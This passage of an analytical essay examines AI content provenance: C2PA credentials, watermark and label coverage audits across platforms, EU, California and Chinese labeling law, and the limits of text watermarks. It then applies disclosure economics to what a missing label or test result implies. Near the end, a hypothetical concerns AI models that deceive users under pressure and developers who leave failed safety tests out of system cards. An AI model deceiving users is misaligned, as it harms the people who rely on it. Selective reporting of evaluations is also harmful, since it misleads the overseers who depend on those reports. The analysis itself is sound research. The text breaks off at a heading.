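Others have reason to avoid credentials. A person filming soldiers or police may be in danger if the file shows when, where and on what device they recorded it. C2PA doesn't require a creator's name, but it is designed to pass on information about media, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes it as carrying data about creators too. The standard lets a device leave some details, such as location, outside the signed part of the file so that someone can delete them later, but this also makes them easier to falsify. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location without detecting the change.

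WITNESS, an organization that helps people document human rights abuses on video, raised this problem early, in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*. It asked what would happen to people who couldn't use authentication tools or chose not to, including those with older or modified phones and those who needed to stay anonymous. WITNESS was concerned that tools meant to help witnesses prove what they had seen could become a requirement for being believed, which many witnesses couldn't meet.

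Newsrooms can partly make up for missing credentials. According to BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, when pictures arrive from sources without C2PA-enabled devices, BBC journalists verify them by hand, and the BBC signs a record of that verification. The credential is then based on the BBC's checks, so the witness's phone doesn't need to support C2PA. This helps only with pictures that a newsroom has chosen and had time to check, and during the first hours of an event most footage won't have been checked this way.

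*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) accepts that only some content will carry credentials and recommends starting where authenticity matters most, with official announcements, widely read news, election information and evidence. It argues that credentials can raise confidence in verified content even if the rest of the internet stays unverified. That holds as long as viewers don't infer anything from a missing credential. If they trust content less because it lacks one, adopting credentials in this order favors institutions over the people who contradict them. A police department's signed video of an arrest would look more reliable than a bystander's unsigned one, even if the bystander's was more complete.

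Viewers could avoid this mistake by asking what share of genuine recordings from similar people in similar places have credentials. If only 1% do, a missing credential should barely lower their trust in a bystander's video. A viewer who expects 90% because they are used to the big news agencies would doubt the video for no good reason.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

People can also reject real evidence when credentials aren't involved. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty person gains when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. LeeYouk describes it as exploiting doubts about authenticity to evade accountability. A politician caught on a recording can call it a deepfake, and some people will believe the claim or at least become unsure.

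*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician among both opponents and supporters, and worked better than apologizing or saying nothing. It was effective when participants had read a text report of the scandal but largely failed when they had seen it on video. The false claims didn't lower general trust in the media.

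The result for video was reassuring at the time, but the researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video became common. A viewer who has since seen many convincing fake videos has more reason to accept a denial. LeeYouk suggests that AI images could also harm real evidence because dramatic synthetic pictures of war and disaster may lead people to expect more spectacle than authentic footage provides, and so to underestimate what happened.

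The liar's dividend depends on someone falsely denying that a recording is real, which was possible before any camera could sign a photograph. A missing credential can cause doubt without anyone calling the recording fake, but only if viewers expect credentials. In Bayesian terms, a denial lowers the viewer's starting belief that the recording is real, and a missing credential then lowers the odds further.

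A denial and a missing credential can add up. Suppose a viewer is 90% sure that a video is real, and a politician's denial cuts this to 70%. If the viewer also expects half of real videos to have a credential, noticing that this one has none lowers the figure to 54%. An intact credential should make the denial harder to believe. Credentials would therefore protect the evidence that has them, but give politicians an extra argument against footage from witnesses who couldn't or didn't dare to sign it.

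## Watermarks on some models' outputs

A watermark or credential leads to a visible label on an AI image only if the image generator adds it, it survives until somebody posts the image, and the platform reads it and displays a label.

The share of AI images that end up labeled is therefore the product of the pass rates at each step, where each rate counts only the images that passed the previous step. If each of the four steps passes 80% of images, coverage is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so steps that each work fairly well can still leave most AI images unlabeled.

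### How many generators add marks

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image systems before EU law required marks. Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, and only 8% adequately labeled deepfakes.

Customers of AI image generators often want pictures with no sign that AI made them. But a company that trains its own models has a reason to watermark their output, because a model can get worse if its training data includes AI-generated material. A small app built on another company's model has less reason to do so.

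In a newer study, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten widely used tools in September 2026 for a realistic picture and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so they got 17 files. Fifteen carried machine-readable signals, and the other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

The two counts don't show how much marking has increased, because the ten popular tools are a more select group than the 50 and include several from the biggest companies. They also don't show what share of AI images carry a mark. One big generator may produce more images than dozens of small ones combined, so that share could be well above or below the share of generators that mark their images.

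### What platforms do with marked files

The researchers then posted the 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube. They used an empty account and standard settings, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. The table's last column comes from a separate sample of about 10,700 public posts and gives the share of AI labels that viewers could see without opening the post's description.

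| Platform | Uploads labeled | Share | Detection methods the platform names | Labels directly visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% | Its own AI tools, industry-standard signals | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% | Its own AI effects, C2PA metadata | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% | None | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% | Its own AI tools, C2PA metadata, an internal system | 82% |
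| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% | | |

Seven of the 59 uploads were Luma files with no machine-readable signal, and platforms labeled two of those anyway. Platforms labeled 34 of the 52 uploads that did have a signal (65%), leaving about a third unlabeled.

Some of the failures are hard to attribute to missing marks. Both OpenAI files had credentials that a public checking tool could verify, but TikTok labeled neither, even though it lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods. X labeled both OpenAI files but neither of Adobe's, which also had verifiable credentials. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that some platforms missed content from other platforms' AI tools.

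These results are close to a best case, since the researchers posted each file as it came from the generator. Many pictures on social media have already been through other apps, each of which may have removed some of the signals. When the researchers downloaded their posts, they found that platforms had stripped most of the original signals, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves a labeled picture from one platform and reposts it on another, the second platform may well be unable to recognize it as AI-generated.

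The test also used only 17 files and one account on a single day, so the difference between Instagram and TikTok could easily be due to which tools the researchers picked.

### Labels on the posts people see

To find out how often real posts carry labels, the same researchers collected posts in August 2026 by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen related to risks such as war, elections and migration, and five were about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers examined 500 of the posts by eye and identified 75 as deepfakes under the EU's definition, which covers AI-generated or manipulated content that people could take for real, whether or not it was meant to deceive.

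Of the 43 deepfakes found under the risk keywords, 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the true rate for such deepfakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Across the whole sample, deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The 33% includes labels that creators added themselves, so watermarks and credentials account for only part of it. In the full collection, creators added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok.

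The rate also covers only fakes that people could recognize. The researchers called a post AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged unclear or free of such signs turned out to have AI labels. A full count would add both labeled and unlabeled fakes, but nobody knows in what proportion.

Earlier audits, as Rijsbosch and colleagues summarize them, mostly found lower rates. In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content in popular TikTok searches and under a quarter on Instagram, counting AI hashtags in captions as labels. An upload test by the publication *Indicator* in 2026 found automatic labels on roughly half of AI files on YouTube, a third on TikTok and 14% on Instagram. That test used only output from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so the rise to 82% on Instagram may partly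 reflect a different choice of files. In early 2024, before Meta introduced its labels, researchers found none on 120 popular Facebook pages that posted many AI images.

Coverage has therefore probably risen a good deal in two years, and viewers have little chance of tracking the change. YouTube's labeling rose sharply for videos posted in the third quarter of 2026, possibly because the company had introduced an internal detection system in May. Such a system could detect fakes from generators that add no marks, but it is less certain than reading a mark, and YouTube lets creators remove labels that are based on it.

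### What an unlabeled image deserves

Suppose half the images in a feed are real photographs and half are AI fakes, and no photograph gets an AI label by mistake. If 40% of the fakes come from generators that add marks, and platforms label 61% of those, labels cover 0.40 × 0.61, or 24%, of the fakes. By the formula for warnings, an unlabeled image then has a 0.57 chance of being real, up from 0.50. This assumes every mark survives until upload. If half of them don't, coverage falls to 12% and the chance to 0.53.

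The table compares this with other levels of coverage.

| Assumption about the fakes | Coverage | Chance that an unlabeled image is real |
|---|---|---|
| All come straight from the ten tools in the upload test | 61% | 0.72 |
| Platforms label them as often as the deepfakes in risky contexts | 33% | 0.60 |
| 40% come from generators that add marks | 24% | 0.57 |
| Most come from people who choose unmarked tools | 5% | 0.51 |
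| A viewer thinks nearly all AI images have labels | 90% (assumed) | 0.91 (believed) |

The realistic figures are all far from what the trusting viewer believes. Even in the first row, more than a quarter of unlabeled images are fake.

### Deceivers can choose their tools

Hoaxers have limited control over which stories fact-checkers check, but they can choose which generator to use. Someone who wants to pass off an invented explosion as news has a reason to pick one that leaves no watermark, while someone making a cartoon of their dog does not.

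Most people who make images for ordinary purposes use tools from the companies that add marks, so most labeled images will be harmless. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many other image tools have little incentive to adopt marks. Susser and colleagues add self-hosted models to that group. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, note that people can also remove marks from AI content or forge them on human work.

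Average coverage can hide how rarely deceptive images are labeled. Suppose a platform's feed contains 1,000 AI images, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are meant to deceive. The platform labels 60% of the harmless ones and 5% of the deceptive ones. Those 545 labels cover about 55% of the AI images, so the platform could report that it labels most of them. But 95 of the 100 deceptive images have no label. Deceptive images are 10% of all the AI images and 21% of the unlabeled ones.

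A platform could raise its average coverage without labeling any more deceptive images. If it started labeling 90% of the harmless images, coverage would rise to about 82%. Viewers who heard this figure would trust unlabeled images more, including the 95 deceptive ones.

The 5% is an assumption, since none of these audits measured which tools deceivers use, but the 2026 audit offers some indirect evidence. Of the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in the annotated sample, 58% had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture. Among those found through risk keywords, 20% to 50% did, depending on the platform. Posts found through AI keywords had labels much more often. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that people who write "AI" in a caption may be more willing to use the label or less inclined to remove the signals, though the caption might also help the platform detect AI content.

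This is consistent with deceivers avoiding marks, but doesn't prove that they do. The 33% rate for deepfakes in risky contexts is also far above 5%. Some people who spread misleading images are careless, or post them as jokes or to attract views, and use the most convenient generator. Since the EU's definition of a deepfake doesn't consider intent, the 33% rate includes their images as well as those of determined deceivers. The rate for deliberate fakes is probably lower, but how much lower is unknown.

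Selection also makes the implied authenticity effect more harmful. As marking becomes more common, people are more likely to take unmarked images as authentic, but the newly marked images are mainly ones that posed little threat anyway.

### What the law requires and leaves out

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act creates two main duties. Providers of generative AI systems must mark their output in a machine-readable format, and those who use such systems to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that the content is artificial. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

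The European Commission published guidelines in July 2026 on what these duties cover. A deepfake's subject can be invented if it could plausibly exist, so a flood in a made-up village can count, but a dragon generally doesn't. Cropping and color correction don't turn a photograph into AI content. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. By August, about 190 organizations had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

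Article 50 leaves a good deal uncovered because it applies to AI systems, meaning products such as apps and websites, and not to the models inside them. A developer that publishes only a model's weights, the files needed to run it, doesn't have to build in a mark, but a company that turns those weights into an app does, even if the app is free and open source. Someone who downloads the weights and makes pictures at home may never use a product the marking rule covers.

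Private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are also exempt from the duty to disclose deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could apply to a large share of the people who make and share AI content on social media. Susser and colleagues mention another exception to labeling, for synthetic content that a person has reviewed, which matters mostly for text.

The AI Act mainly affects the first step of the chain. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It requires the largest ones to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. The law doesn't directly oblige them to use labels, although the Commission clearly expects them to in its guidance. The law also doesn't specify how a platform should detect AI content or what a label should look like. Of the four platforms in the audit, X doesn't require creators to label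 AI content, and Instagram's requirement doesn't cover still images.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It gave their providers until 2 August 2026 to start putting a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. It doesn't cover text or smaller systems. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data and show it to users, and sites that offer models for download may not knowingly host systems that add no disclosure. People can keep using the copies they already have. The law doesn't require private users to label what they post.

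China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, apply more broadly, covering AI providers, platforms and users. Companies that offer AI services to the public must put a label in the file's metadata, and also a visible one where the content could confuse people. Platforms must check for the metadata label and tell viewers when they find it. If they find no label but see other traces of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. Users must declare AI content when they post it, which goes further than the EU's rule for private individuals. However, a user may ask a provider for a file without the visible label. The duty on public services also doesn't cover privately run models, so their output may reach a platform with no detectable sign of AI unless the user declares it.

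### "No watermark found"

People who don't want to rely on a platform's labels can check a file themselves. Most people want to know whether any AI model made the file, but most companies' tools look mainly for the company's own marks, so a negative result doesn't rule out another company's model.

Suppose half the images in circulation are AI-generated, one company made a fifth of those, and its detector recognizes 90% of its own images. Before the check, there is a 10% chance that a given image came from this company. If the detector finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1%, but the chance that the image is a real photograph rises only from 50% to 55%.

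Companies differ in how plainly they admit the limits of watermark checks. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, calls a negative result "an absence of detected evidence" and notes that the check doesn't cover other companies' models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that a missing mark doesn't mean AI had no part in the content.

The Gemini app has given answers as overconfident as the wording on Google's help page. When a reviewer for TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made* uploaded a random picture from the internet, the app replied that the picture "is not made with Google AI" and that the app couldn't tell whether other AI tools had generated it.

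Even a careful tool can confuse someone who reads only some of its results. OpenAI's developer interface checks images for a credential and a SynthID watermark and reports each result separately, with no overall verdict. In OpenAI's example, the tool detects the credential but not the watermark in the same picture.

For credentials, the result is "detected" only if OpenAI issued the credential and it records that AI generated the image. An image from Adobe's generator could have a valid credential stating that AI made it and still come back as "not_detected". The response may name the issuer in another field, but software that reads only the main result would treat that image much like one with no record.

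Detectors that read several companies' watermarks can help. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces that its SynthID Detector, previously open to testers such as journalists, is becoming available to everyone. Unlike the Gemini app's checker, it also reads marks from Google's partners, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

If shared detectors caught 63% of all AI images, a negative result would raise the chance that an image is real from 0.50 to 0.73. This would be useful, but the AI images they missed would include those from people who deliberately picked a generator outside the scheme.

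### Text

Watermarks are rarer and weaker in text than in images. Google has used its text watermark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version of it in August 2026 and now applies it worldwide, although text from six of its older models may not carry it reliably if developers change certain settings. OpenAI made its own text watermark optional for developers and began adding it to its coding tool, Codex, in the EU. In an October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI said it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU. A passage that ChatGPT wrote for someone outside the EU may well have no watermark.

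A text watermark depends on the model having a choice between words that would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark has nothing to influence. Computer code also offers few free choices. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in somebody's essay, nearly all the words are still the author's, and the few changes may carry too little of the watermark to detect. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word.

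In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked text by mistake. It caught 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. At 400 tokens, it caught 56% of one model's passages and 59% of the other's.

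For code, the detector did barely better than guessing, scoring 0.55 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple scoring method rather than the trained detector that is also available, so companies may get better results with their own detectors.

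At these rates, a missing watermark in a short text is weak evidence that a person wrote it, even under ideal conditions. Suppose people wrote half of a set of 200-token passages, a single model that always adds a watermark wrote the other half, and the checker has the right key. If the detector finds no watermark in a passage, the chance that a person wrote it rises from 0.50 to 0.62. For 400-token passages, it rises to about 0.70. Both figures would be lower if the machine-written passages came from several companies' models and the checker had only one company's key.

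Making detectors safer for human writers could weaken this evidence further. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that detectors advertised as having a 1% false-alarm rate can far exceed it. With the worst of 1,000 possible keys, the rate went above 40% for some kinds of content.

Some guarantees about false positives hold only on average over all the secret keys a company might have drawn. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%. But a company uses one key for everything, so if it drew the tenth, it will wrongly flag one human text in ten. Other detectors set their cutoff using a sample of ordinary text and fail on text unlike it, such as Python code. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from its technical report, so the real one may behave differently.

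For watermarks whose guarantee is an average over keys, Dao and colleagues propose requiring stronger evidence. To keep false alarms at 1% overall, a company could accept a 0.5% chance of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5% false-alarm rate with a good one. The p-value cutoff is then the product of the two, 0.0025%, which is 400 times stricter than 1%. They found that this makes most watermarks only slightly harder to detect. But any watermarked passage that the stricter test misses is grouped with those where no watermark was found, so protecting people from false accusations makes a negative result slightly less informative.

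Most readers can't run any of these tests. Anthropic limits its text detector to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. OpenAI accepts applications from approved organizations, and Google DeepMind's public detector takes images, video and audio. The code's signatories have no shared detector for text, so even an approved fact-checker would have to try each company's tool separately.

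## What silence means when it is chosen

Sellers who decide what to tell buyers about their own goods have a reason to speak when the truth is flattering and to keep quiet when it isn't, so their silence gives buyers some information. By contrast, nobody is hiding anything when a post has no label because a fact-checker never got round to it, or when a photograph is unsigned because the phone can't sign it. Economists have studied sellers' silence since around 1980, and their best-known result is that buyers should sometimes assume the worst.

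### Five sellers

Suppose five people are selling used cars that look the same but are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each has a mechanic's report that states the car's true value. They can show the report or withhold it, but they can't forge it, and buyers know that every seller has one.

If nobody shows a report, buyers will pay the average, $3,000. The owner of the $5,000 car can get more by showing the report. The four silent cars are then worth $2,500 on average, so the owner of the $4,000 car should show theirs too. That brings the average for silent cars down to $2,000, so the owner of the $3,000 car should also show theirs. The average is now $1,500, and the owner of the $2,000 car does the same. Only the $1,000 car is left, and buyers can tell what it is worth from its owner's silence.

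Economists call this process unraveling. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) showed that it works even on a monopolist who will never see the customer again. In his example, the monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples, knows how many are in each box, and can't lie about it. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A law against lying may therefore be enough, without another law that forces sellers to disclose.

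Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. If a salesman has ten test results and the buyer can take in three, the salesman presents the best three, and the buyer should assume the other seven are no better than the weakest of those. This is milder than assuming the worst, because the buyer's limited time gives the salesman an honest reason to leave results out.

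Full unraveling needs three conditions:

- Disclosure costs the sender nothing, and readers can verify it.
- Everyone knows that the sender holds the information.
- Readers are sceptical about whatever the sender leaves out, and the sender knows this.

The second condition is especially hard to meet. Milgrom pointed out that his model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which is very hard to do in practice. A car owner can prove what a mechanic's report says, but would struggle to prove that they never had the car inspected. Milgrom suggested studying sellers who hold an unknown amount of data, but left that to others.

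### Senders who may have no evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of his answers was that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general equation for how much a silent sender is worth to readers. It becomes simple if quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so that the average is 0.5. Let q be the probability that a sender holds evidence of their quality, and let x be the value that readers put on a sender who stays silent. A sender with evidence will show it if their quality is above x and keep quiet otherwise. The silent senders therefore come from two groups:

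- Senders without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all senders, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Senders hiding evidence of a quality below x make up a share qx, and their average quality is x/2.

Readers who understand this will value silence at the average quality of the two groups together, which is

x = [(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] / [(1 − q) + qx]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting terms gives

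qx²/2 + (1 − q)x − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1 is √(1 − q) / [1 + √(1 − q)]. The table shows what it implies.

| Chance that a sender holds evidence (q) | Value of silence (x) | Senders who stay silent | Silent senders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Only the very worst | All |

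The last row is the unraveling result. In the other rows, some senders with bad evidence can successfully hide it, because their silence looks the same as that of senders who have no evidence.

As with coverage for credentials, silence looks worse when more senders are known to hold evidence (a higher q). Unlike with marks that are missing by chance, the reason here is that senders choose whether to publish. When 90% of senders hold evidence, silence is worth 0.24, but it would be worth 0.50 if all of them published their evidence whatever it showed.

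Readers can misjudge q, the share of senders who hold evidence, just as they can misjudge coverage. If they think q is 50% when it is 90%, they will estimate a silent sender's quality at 0.41, and every sender whose evidence shows a lower quality will stay silent. The true average quality of the silent senders is then 0.27.

Readers may also be unsure how selective senders are about what they publish. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that if senders start hiding more of their middling results, the value of silence can go up or down, because a silent sender is more likely to be hiding something, but what they are hiding is less bad on average. If readers instead learn that more senders hold evidence, and senders are as selective as before, silence always looks worse.

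A reputation for candor helps a silent sender. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) extends Dye's equation to managers who hide bad news only some of the time. If senders hold evidence with probability 0.9 but only half of them would ever hide it, silence is worth 0.30, compared with 0.24 if all of them would. The gain is small because most candid senders have published and so aren't silent.

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that disclosure costs can also stop the unraveling, even if everyone knows that the sender holds the evidence. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or the harm from telling competitors something useful. A sender discloses only if their quality exceeds the value of silence by more than the cost. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cost is 0.1, senders above 0.2 disclose and silence is worth 0.1. If the cost is 0.3, only those above 0.6 disclose and silence is worth 0.3, so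 a fairly good sender may well stay silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses and silence gives no information about quality. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) notes Verrecchia's later result that senders disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. Smith suggests using costs to explain silence when managers plainly have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts they must file. When investors can't tell whether managers have it, as with drug trials whose results arrive at unknown times, Smith suggests using Dye's model.

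### Are readers sceptical enough?

All these models assume that readers work out why a sender might be silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender did or didn't disclose. Both players also reported what they expected, which made it possible to check whether mistakes came from wrong beliefs or from failing to act on correct ones.

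Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so the unraveling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, in both their actions and their stated beliefs. Senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

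Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough of silence when they did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn how to interpret silence if they keep finding out what was withheld. Outside a laboratory, people seldom get this feedback. Someone who buys a product with no safety rating may never learn what the rating would have been, and if the product turns out fine, they learn to treat a missing rating as harmless.

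Credulous readers also cause more silence. Suppose 90% of senders hold evidence, as in the third row of the table, but readers treat silent senders as average and value them at 0.50. Every sender whose evidence shows below-average quality will hide it. The share of senders who stay silent rises from 32% with sceptical readers to 55%. The silent senders' true average quality is 0.30, so readers overvalue them by 0.20.

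A laboratory game makes it somewhat easier to be sceptical than everyday life does, because it draws the receiver's attention to the sender's choice to disclose. People who don't notice that a padlock is missing from their web browser won't ask why. But the game also made scepticism harder in some ways, because the players knew nothing about each other's reputation and had no journalists or rival sellers to point out what a sender had left out.

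### Restaurants that keep their grades to themselves

Restaurant hygiene grades nearly meet the conditions for unraveling, since inspectors do the verifying and showing a grade costs almost nothing. In October 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants choose whether to receive a grade from A to D and have it posted on the county's website. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) covers about 65,000 routine inspections under this system. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, though the theory predicts that nearly every restaurant will disclose. The share fell slightly over the first 18 months.

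The county's website showed the words "not participating" where a restaurant's grade would have been, so visitors didn't have to notice that the grade was missing. The county also published every violation the inspectors found, so anyone could work out the grade with one more click and some calculation. Bederson and colleagues used this information to grade the nonparticipating restaurants and found that 49% would have received an A.

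Restaurants with an A were the most likely to disclose their grade, followed by those with a B, then those with a C or D. Silent restaurants therefore had worse grades on average, as the theory predicts. But a diner who assumed the worst about every silent restaurant would have been badly wrong about half of them.

Among A restaurants, those with better Yelp reviews and cleaner past inspections were less likely to disclose their grade. Bederson and colleagues call this countersignaling, in which a restaurant that customers already admire sets itself apart from merely decent ones by not trying to prove its quality. They mention a finding by Harbaugh and To that economics professors avoid calling themselves "Doctor" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings.

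More mundane explanations could account for some of the silence. The manager had to decide before the inspection, without knowing the grade, so the choice was not quite the one Grossman and Milgrom described. The owner might also have been out when the inspector arrived, leaving an employee to accept the default of not participating. Bederson and colleagues tested several alternatives and found that some explain part of the variation, but the pattern among A restaurants remained.

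Inspectors in the United Kingdom rate food businesses from 0 to 5. Displaying the rating is compulsory in Wales and Northern Ireland but voluntary in England. When the Food Standards Agency sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses in late 2025, they saw a rating sticker at 95% of those in Wales, 92% in Northern Ireland and 70% in England.

In England, food businesses with better hygiene ratings are more likely to display them. Food Safety News' *Only a quarter of firms with low hygiene ratings display scores* (2020) reported that almost three quarters of businesses rated 5 displayed their rating, as did 45% of those rated 4, 31% of those rated 3 and a quarter of those rated 0 to 2. In 2025, the Food Standards Agency visited 413 English businesses rated 0 to 2 and found a sticker at 18% of them.

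A missing hygiene rating sticker in England is weak evidence of a dirty kitchen. Only about 3% of English food businesses have a rating of 0 to 2. If 82% of those show no sticker, and 30% of all businesses show none, then about 8% of businesses without a sticker have a rating that low. A missing sticker therefore raises the chance of a low rating from about 3% to 8%, but a customer can still expect a rating of 3 or more.

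Many of the other 92% have ordinary reasons for their silence. When the agency asked English businesses why they didn't display a rating, 26% said they had nowhere suitable to put it and 18% said they had never received a sticker. These answers may be partly excuses, since 86% of English businesses claimed to display a sticker but only 70% did. But if the answers are true, these businesses are like Dye's senders without evidence, and their silence makes it harder to identify the businesses that have something to hide.

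In the visits to low-rated businesses, only one of the 71 with a sticker on show was displaying its current rating. Most seem to have left up a sticker from an earlier inspection. The models don't allow for this, because they assume that a sender can stay silent but can't deceive. Customers could have caught these businesses by looking up the rating on the agency's website. In this group, a missing sticker was less misleading than a visible one. Among English food businesses in general, though, 95% of the stickers on display were correct.

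### When silence hurts the sender and when it helps

The multiplier for missing marks, (1 − k)/(1 − c), also works for chosen silence if k is the share of good senders who disclose their quality and c is the share of bad senders who do. Good senders choose to disclose more often than bad ones, so k is larger than c and silence should lower belief that the sender is good. In Dye's model with q at 0.9, if any quality above 0.5 counts as good, 90% of good senders and 47% of bad ones disclose. Silence then lowers the chance that a sender is good from 50% to 16%.

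Sceptical readers therefore produce the reverse effect. It should be strongest when readers know that nearly every sender has evidence and could easily publish it. It should be weak when many senders have no evidence, when publishing is difficult, or when the sender is so well regarded that they don't need to prove anything.

Credulous readers who ignore silence altogether keep the belief they already had about a silent sender, which is too high, so they treat a sender with bad results as an average one. This isn't an implied truth effect, because their belief hasn't risen. Silence raises belief only if readers expect bad news to be disclosed more often than good news. That expectation is sensible when a fact-checker decides what to mark, or when a law or the fear of a lawsuit forces people to admit problems. If 60% of bad senders had to disclose their results and only 20% of good ones chose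 to, silence would double the odds that a sender was good.

Some senders publish bad news without being forced to. Smith cites research showing that companies issue more forecasts of bad news than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, perhaps because managers want a reputation for honesty or worry about being sued later. A reader who has seen a company admit to several problems might reasonably view its silence about another more favorably. That reader could be mistaken, though, if the company admits to small problems and keeps quiet about large ones. Readers of AI developers' safety reports can face the same difficulty.

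## Safety documents that report some tests and not others

A reader who finds nothing about a risk in a system card can't tell whether the developer skipped the test, passed it or failed it. How to interpret the omission depends on how many developers run the test and what they do with the results.

Suppose there are 100 models, half of which deceive their users under pressure. For each of two publishing habits, the table shows the chance that a model doesn't have this problem if its model card doesn't mention it.

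| Developers who run the test | They publish 75% of good results and 25% of bad ones | They publish every bad result and half of the good ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% | 57% |
| All | 25% | 100% |

When developers tend to disclose bad results, a missing test result should raise trust, which is the implied truth effect. The reverse should happen when they tend to report only good results, because readers then have reason to suspect that the missing result was bad. Both effects are small if most developers never run the test.

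Readers have to guess which cell of the table applies, and a long, frank card moves their guess towards the bottom right. A developer that publishes 40 test results, several of them embarrassing, seems to test for everything and hide nothing, so a reader could assume it has ruled out any risk missing from the card. If the developer never ran the test for that risk, the right figure is 50%, and the reader's near-certainty comes entirely from results about other risks. Readers would be less trusting of a two-page card with only good scores, so the better card can mislead them more about what it leaves out.

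The case that readers make these mistakes rests on theory and evidence from other fields, such as Jin and colleagues' laboratory game and the restaurant grades in Arizona. System cards may have more attentive readers than restaurant grades do. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the reported results instead of running their own tests. Free Systems invites people to compare models and look for gaps on *Model Cards*, a website that presents system cards as trading cards. But even careful readers seldom find out what a developer withheld.

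### What auditors found missing

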